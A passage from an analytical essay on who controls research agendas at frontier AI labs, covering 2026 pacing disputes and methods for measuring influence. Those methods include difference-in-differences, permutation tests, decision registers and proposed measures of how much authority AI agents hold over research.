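The critics instead suspect that a lab might value leadership and fast progress so highly that a joint slowdown would be worth only 1 to it. The lab would then race even if its rivals were certain to stop, and its talk of competition would be an excuse.

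The labs' statements in 2026 fit the first two versions. Within nine hours, four rivals endorsed a slower pace, and Amodei wrote that a six-week delay was "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

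Anthropic partly met that challenge, and its shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the delay. This weakens the claim that shareholders would force a listed lab to keep racing, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price might have fallen if the delay had been six months. The delay also shows that competition leaves a lab some freedom, so in Lukes's terms Anthropic's leaders bear some responsibility for the pace they choose.

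Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the critics' case in more detail. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company pushes its rivals to adopt its safety practices. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy works to some extent for a company not in the lead. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is choosing to race towards superintelligence in order to influence others, and that this is a bad bargain if its own safety practices are inadequate. More than 100 protesters made a similar complaint outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

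Anthropic's leaders adopted a 14-day delay but want everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. If they are sincere, the difference roughly measures how much competition keeps them from waiting longer. If they are not, they have asked for a strict rule that they do not expect Congress to pass. The staff transfers fit the first explanation better, since moving senior researchers away from capability work is a large sacrifice to make just for appearances. The second would be more plausible if Anthropic resisted a bill that contained the waiting period it had proposed.

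So far, each lab's leaders have decided when it pauses and for how long. Staff and outside critics may have influenced those decisions, but they have not won the government support or the ban they asked for.

### The outcomes together

| Dispute | Who had the right to decide | Whose wishes prevailed | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI's non-profit board | Altman, staff and Microsoft | Leadership |
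| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–26 | OpenAI's board, subject to the attorneys general | The company on its legal form, the attorneys general on non-profit control | Ownership, with some power over release |
| Anthropic's withdrawn models, 2026 | The Commerce Department | The government for 19 days, then unclear | Release |
| Supply-chain designation, 2026 | The Pentagon, subject to the courts | Neither side fully | Use |
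| Pacing, 2026 | Each lab's leaders | Mostly those leaders | Pace of research |

Five cases are too few to support a general rule. Even if one party had won four of five randomly chosen disputes, the 95 percent confidence interval for its long-run success rate would run from 28 to 99 percent. These five are also not a random sample, since they became famous because they were unusual. Only one directly concerned research.

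Studying disputes misses the cases where the parties agreed. OpenAI's leaders and Microsoft may have wanted the same research for years, in which case a list of conflicts would not show which of them could have insisted on it. Most decisions about compute probably cause no public argument, and they may shape the agenda more than all five disputes did.

Parties also give way in advance, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, which leaves no order, lawsuit or defeat to record. Others will challenge a party less often if it reliably gets its way, so a count of open disputes may miss its power entirely.

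## What evidence would settle the question

An alternative to studying disputes is to wait until one party's position changes and then check whether the research changes too. Each answer to the question of who sets the agenda predicts that the research will change after a different event.

| If these people decide | Event to watch | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
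| Investors | A funding round with a new lead investor | Research moves towards what that investor wants | Investors with different aims come and go, and the research stays the same |
| Boards | New directors | The board starts refusing large projects it used to approve, or the reverse | Directors known to prefer other research approve the same plans |
| Governments | A new law takes effect | Labs that the law covers change course, and similar labs outside it do not | Both groups change alike |
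| Researchers | A senior researcher leaves | That person's line of work shrinks, although its budget was secure | A successor continues it on the same scale |

An observer should decide beforehand what to measure (for example, each project's share of research compute), how large a change would count, and over what period. Otherwise almost any event could appear to have had an effect, because some project will have grown in some month afterward. If the research changed after none of these events, the most likely remaining candidates for who sets the agenda would be the executives who allocate compute. The observer could then check whether the research changes when a company replaces its chief executive or chief scientist.

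Real events rarely isolate one party's influence, because several changes tend to happen at once. In November 2023 OpenAI lost most of its board and, in practice, its chief scientist within a few days, while Microsoft showed how much leverage it had. If the Superalignment team's compute shortage did worsen afterwards, this would fit three of the four predictions. The empty seat on Anthropic's board from May 2026 looks like a cleaner test of directors' influence, but in the same months the government made the company withdraw two models, and security incidents led it to pause some training.

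A researcher's departure can also result from the change it seems to explain. Jan Leike left OpenAI after his team had run short of compute, so his exit cannot have caused that shortage. A departure due to illness or a visa problem is a better test because the reason is unrelated to the state of the project.

### A completed study: professors who left for industry

In economics, a natural experiment is an outside event that changes one party's resources or powers, letting economists measure the effect of the change. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, treated the departure of AI professors for companies as close to a natural experiment, to test whether students at the affected universities founded fewer AI startups.

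Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 AI professors at North American universities who took a company job or founded a startup between 2004 and 2018. Seventy also kept a university post. For each of 84 universities, the researchers calculated the share of AI professors who left each year and averaged it over several years. If one of seven professors left over three years, the average would be about 4.8 percent a year (1/7 divided by 3). They then compared each university with itself in other years, adjusting for changes that affected all universities at once.

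The design depends on when professors left. Most students who graduated in 2015 would have arrived too late to study with a professor who left between 2009 and 2011, but many could have studied with one who left between 2012 and 2014. If missing a professor's teaching harms students, the earlier departures should harm them more.

That is roughly what Gofman and Jin found. When departures of tenured professors rose by one standard deviation, the number of AI founders among later graduates fell by about 5 percent. A one-standard-deviation rise in tenured departures four to six years before graduation went with a 20 percent drop, or $1.66 million, in the early funding of graduates' AI startups. Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect.

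Gofman and Jin also looked for other causes. Students' information technology startups that did not use AI showed no effect, which suggests that the universities were not in general decline. A local downturn was also unlikely, since 87 percent of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city from their university. The affected universities did not enrol fewer winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships in AI, so the best students did not seem to be avoiding them. Gofman and Jin conclude that students probably learned less about AI.

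However, professors do not leave at random. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that researchers who used deep learning were much more likely to move to industry, and that companies tend to recruit influential people. A university's AI group might decline for reasons of its own and lose both its best-known professors and its most ambitious AI students. The comparison with non-AI startups could not detect this decline, because the university's other software founders would carry on as before.

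The timing evidence for funding is also weaker than the study's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, but the main results show a 17 percent drop in funding when tenured professors left in that period. The drop stops being significant only when the researchers leave out master's students.

The direction of the funding result is more believable than its size. One standard deviation of tenured departures in the earlier period was 1.2 percentage points, so losing one professor in seven would be about four times as large. Taken literally, the model implies that this departure would cut funding by nearly 60 percent.

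The study measured startups, not research topics, so it cannot show that companies changed what anyone studied. But its design could be adapted to test whether a lab's departed head of robotics had controlled that work. An observer could check whether robotics projects shrank only after the departure and whether unrelated projects carried on as usual.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a new lead investor buys into a lab. A year later, product-related projects make up 42 percent of its research, up from 30 percent. At five comparison labs the average has risen from 28 to 34 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

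| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with the new investor | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| Average of the other five | 28% | 34% | 6 points |
| Gap between them | 2 points | 8 points | 6 points |

The whole industry was turning towards products, so the lab would probably have moved in that direction without the investor. If its figure would have risen by 6 points anyway, as it did at the other labs, then the investor's arrival caused the remaining 6 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

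*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions behind the difference-in-differences method. The main one is parallel trends, meaning that the lab and the comparison group would have changed by the same amount without the investor. They may start at different levels.

Researchers often check this by looking at whether the groups moved together beforehand. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss real differences in trends, and that relying on a passed check can itself distort the estimate. One alternative is to assume that the groups diverged no more afterwards than they ever had before. If the gap between the lab and the others had never moved by more than 2 points in a year, the investor's effect would be between 4 and 8 points. If it had once moved by 7 points, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 13, so researchers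 could not conclude that the investor had made the lab more product-focused.

The method also assumes that the event had no effect before it happened. Funding rounds take months to negotiate, and a lab might take on product work to attract an investor. If the lab had raised the share from 27 to 30 percent for that reason, the full effect would be 9 points. The event must not affect the comparison labs either. If they had copied their rival, and their share would otherwise have risen only to 32 percent, the effect would be 8 points.

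An effect of 6 points would still not show that the investor gave any instructions. The lab may have used the money to hire engineers, who then proposed product work. Or its leaders may have already planned the change and chosen an investor who liked it, in which case the parallel trends assumption fails. Myers's study of medical grants found that money can shift scientists' choice of topics slightly, but those grants specified a subject, and an investment in a whole company usually does not.

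Percentages can also mislead. If the share of projects unrelated to products fell from 70 to 58 percent while the lab tripled its total number of projects, the number unrelated to products would still grow about two and a half times. Whether the investor had narrowed the lab's research would depend on whether the percentage or the number mattered more.

### Why six labs are too few for statistics alone

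A difference of 6 points might be chance. The usual way of calculating a margin of error fails when only one lab has a new investor, because a single case cannot show how much such cases vary. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated one affected unit and 100 unaffected ones, with no real effect. A standard test that should have wrongly found an effect 5 percent of the time did so 84 percent of the time. With five affected units, the rate was still 15 percent.

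A permutation test avoids this problem by repeating the calculation as if each lab in turn were the one with the new investor. Suppose the other five labs' shares rose by 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 points. The real estimate is the 12-point rise at the lab with the investor minus their average of 6, or 6 points. The same calculation gives 2.4 points for the lab that rose by 9 and −4.8 for the lab that rose by 3. None of the five false estimates is as large as the real one. But by chance alone, the lab with the investor would still come first one time in six, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance, is 1/6, or about 17 percent.

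With six labs, the test cannot reach even the 10 percent significance level, even if the share had risen by 60 points. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that a study with one affected unit needs at least 10 others to reach that level and 20 to reach the more common 5 percent level. There are not 20 comparable frontier labs. The test also assumes that the labs' shares are equally variable, which is doubtful if one lab has 50 projects and another has 300. Relabelling three projects at the lab with 50 would move its share by 6 points.

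Frequent records can partly make up for the small number of labs. If an investor had no effect on a lab, the chance that the lab's largest monthly change in 40 months would come just after the investor arrived would be one in 40. This works only if the earlier months are a good guide to normal variation, and frontier labs have been changing too quickly to safely assume that.

Combining the comparison with evidence about how the decision was made would be more useful. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the investor influenced the research. The lab would show the largest rise one time in six by chance, and perhaps two times in three if the investor had influenced it. Seeing that rise makes influence four times as likely as no influence, a probability of 80 percent. Suppose the observer then finds an email in which the investor asked for the change before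 anyone at the lab had suggested it. If such an email is five times as likely to exist when the investor has influence, the probability rises to 95 percent. If the observer instead finds that the chief scientist had drafted the plan before the investor appeared, and such a draft is ten times as likely without influence, the probability falls from 80 to 29 percent. The exact numbers are guesses, but one dated document can matter as much as the statistical comparison.

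### The records that would help most

| Record | What it could show | Who could obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute use by project and month | Whether the research changed, and when | Embedded evaluators; European regulators; California, if SB 27 passes | Labs choose the categories |
| Rejected proposals | What managers turned down, and why | Embedded evaluators; courts | Leaves out ideas nobody wrote down |
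| Board minutes | Whether directors changed plans or only approved them | Shareholders with a proper purpose under Delaware law; attorneys general | Often brief and carefully worded |
| Investor agreements | What an investor could demand | Regulators; the public, if a listed company must file them | Show rights, not their use |
| Court exhibits | What leaders said privately at the time | Opposing parties, then often the public | Each side picks what helps its case |
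| Embedded evaluators' reports | How the other records fit together | The public, after redaction | The lab may control access and redactions |

Compute records and rejected proposals would help most, especially together. Compute records show what a lab did, and rejected proposals show what else it could have done and who wanted it. A dated list of the Superalignment team's requests for more compute, with each reply and the reason for it, would settle much of what Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about. Investor agreements are easier to get but less informative, since an investor may hold a veto for years without using it.

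Compute records also matter because without them people can easily credit the wrong cause. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the figure drops below half after allowing for growth in research compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. If progress doubled while compute stayed the same, labour must have grown to about 3.5 times its earlier level. If compute also doubled, labour need only have doubled. An observer who saw only the faster progress could credit AI agents with gains that came from executives' decision to buy more chips. Even the split between AI and compute is debatable, because Tadepalli thinks that more productive researchers gave Anthropic a reason to buy more chips.

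Embedded evaluators are the outsiders best placed to see all these records at once. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on its assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Tracing a year of research decisions would probably take longer, since the evaluators would have to reconstruct who proposed what.

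More access will not necessarily bring agreement. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic plans to admit embedded evaluators from several organisations to check measurements such as how it allocates compute. If the evaluators reached their conclusions separately, readers could at least see where they disagreed.

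### A public register of decisions

Two proposals from late 2026 would have labs keep better records as they work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that one named person answer for each consequential decision. Before acting, the lab would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The lab would add the outcome later.

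An independent supervisor would read the full record of each decision, and the public would see a summary with the name of the decision's owner, any challenges to the decision, and what happened. Only the supervisor would know the challengers' names, so that junior employees could object safely. The summary would include the name of anyone who overrode a warning. The lab would also publish a list of who holds each power and who can override the holder. A lab could begin publishing without a law or an agreement with its rivals.

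A lab's account of who can say no counts as an answer only if it includes a named owner, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop work that the lab has used or tested. A lab that has never used or tested such a power may say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most telling measure. It would also fairly measure dissenters' influence if the lab excluded trivial changes.

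The register records who decided and who objected, but not who first proposed the idea, so it doesn't fully show who sets the agenda. A chief scientist who approved nearly everything that subordinates suggested could appear as the owner of 300 decisions. It would help to add the proposer's name and to treat every refusal of compute above a certain amount as a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues do want the register to cover the choices that lead up to a release, such as which tests to run.

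The paper supports the design with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, but acknowledges that these are only illustrations and do not show that the design would work at an AI lab. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Measuring what AI agents decide

A register of human decisions would miss any choices that labs leave to AI agents. In their report for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues propose several measures of how far agents set research directions:

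- how independently agents perform each type of research task, on a scale from 0 to 5
- which lines of research have agents leading every task
- how much compute agents may spend on experiments without asking anyone
- which major decisions the lab reserves for people

The second measure matters because an average doesn't show how the work is distributed. If Claude leads 26 percent of the work, as Anthropic reports, it could be leading about a quarter of the tasks in every line of research, or every task in about a quarter of the lines. In the second case, people might have much less influence over those lines.

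The compute measure is probably the most useful, because it tracks what agents can do without permission and is harder to inflate than a description of their role. It could also apply to people. The amount of compute each team can use without approval would show how much real authority a lab's leaders have delegated.

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest testing whether people catch flawed proposals before approving them. The lab would mix deliberately flawed proposals with those that agents submit for major decisions, then count how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected only eight out of 20, the agents would have much of the real authority over those decisions, even if the rules gave it to people. American airport security uses a similar test, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Reviewers who suspect a test are likely to be more careful than usual,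 so the results may overstate how many flawed proposals they normally catch.

The companies would report these measures to the government, in public safety reports, or both, and outside assessors would check them. The proposal is less ambitious than a full decision register and easier to verify, but it measures only how authority is divided between people and AI, not how it is divided among executives, directors and investors.

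### Trade secrets, security and records written for show

Labs have good reasons not to publish everything. If a lab disclosed that it had suddenly given a training method ten times as much compute, its rivals would learn that the method worked. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's assessment. But this is mainly an objection to publishing details quickly. Anthropic has already disclosed the share of research compute that goes to safety, and rivals could learn little more if it divided the rest into similarly broad categories. Details could follow after a year or two, or go only to evaluators. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which lets readers judge how much is missing.

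Disclosure can also create security risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that a map of who holds each power shows outsiders whom to pressure, and that a record of a safety decision may describe a weakness an attacker could use. They propose that a lab or government may keep the record's contents secret but never its existence. Outsiders would then know that a decision was made and who owned it, but they would still need the contents to learn why a lab chose one research direction over another.

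The hardest problem is that people write differently when they expect an audience. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote publicly in August about how much AI was speeding up its research with the private version that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement was defensible but left out important doubts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, concluded that the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

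A decision register would encourage the same behaviour. A lab could record an objection only after making its choice, or classify a product feature as safety research. Directors might settle disagreements by telephone and keep them out of the minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect labs to game their measures as soon as the results have consequences, and propose that the supervisor keep raw logs, check a sample of decisions and publish any change in the counting rules. An evaluator could also compare the register with records that staff keep for practical reasons, such as logs of how jobs are assigned to chips. The people who classify projects as safety or product work should not know which investor arrived or when.

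Even an honestly kept register could change the research. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A research manager whose name is on every failed project may stop backing unusual ones. If labs adopted registers at different times, a comparison like the one with the new investor could help show whether this was happening, though it would rely on the same handful of labs.
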